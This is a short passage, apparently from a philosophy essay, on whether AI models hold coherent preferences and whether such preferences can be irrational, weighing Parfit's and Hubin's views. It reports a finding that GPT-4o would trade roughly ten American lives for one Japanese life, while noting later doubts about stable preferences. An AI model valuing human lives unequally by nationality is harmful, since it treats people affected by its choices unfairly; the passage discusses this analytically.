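percent of the time, which is close to chance.

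These experiments are evidence about which preferences the models have and how coherent they are, but not about whether a coherent preference can be irrational. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. The later results give us reason to doubt that models have stable preferences of this kind. If GPT-4o did have this one, Parfit could call it arbitrary, like the preference of the altruist who cares much less about people more than a mile away. Hubin could ask from whose point of view it was arbitrary, and we couldn't settle which of them was right by observing more of the model's choices.
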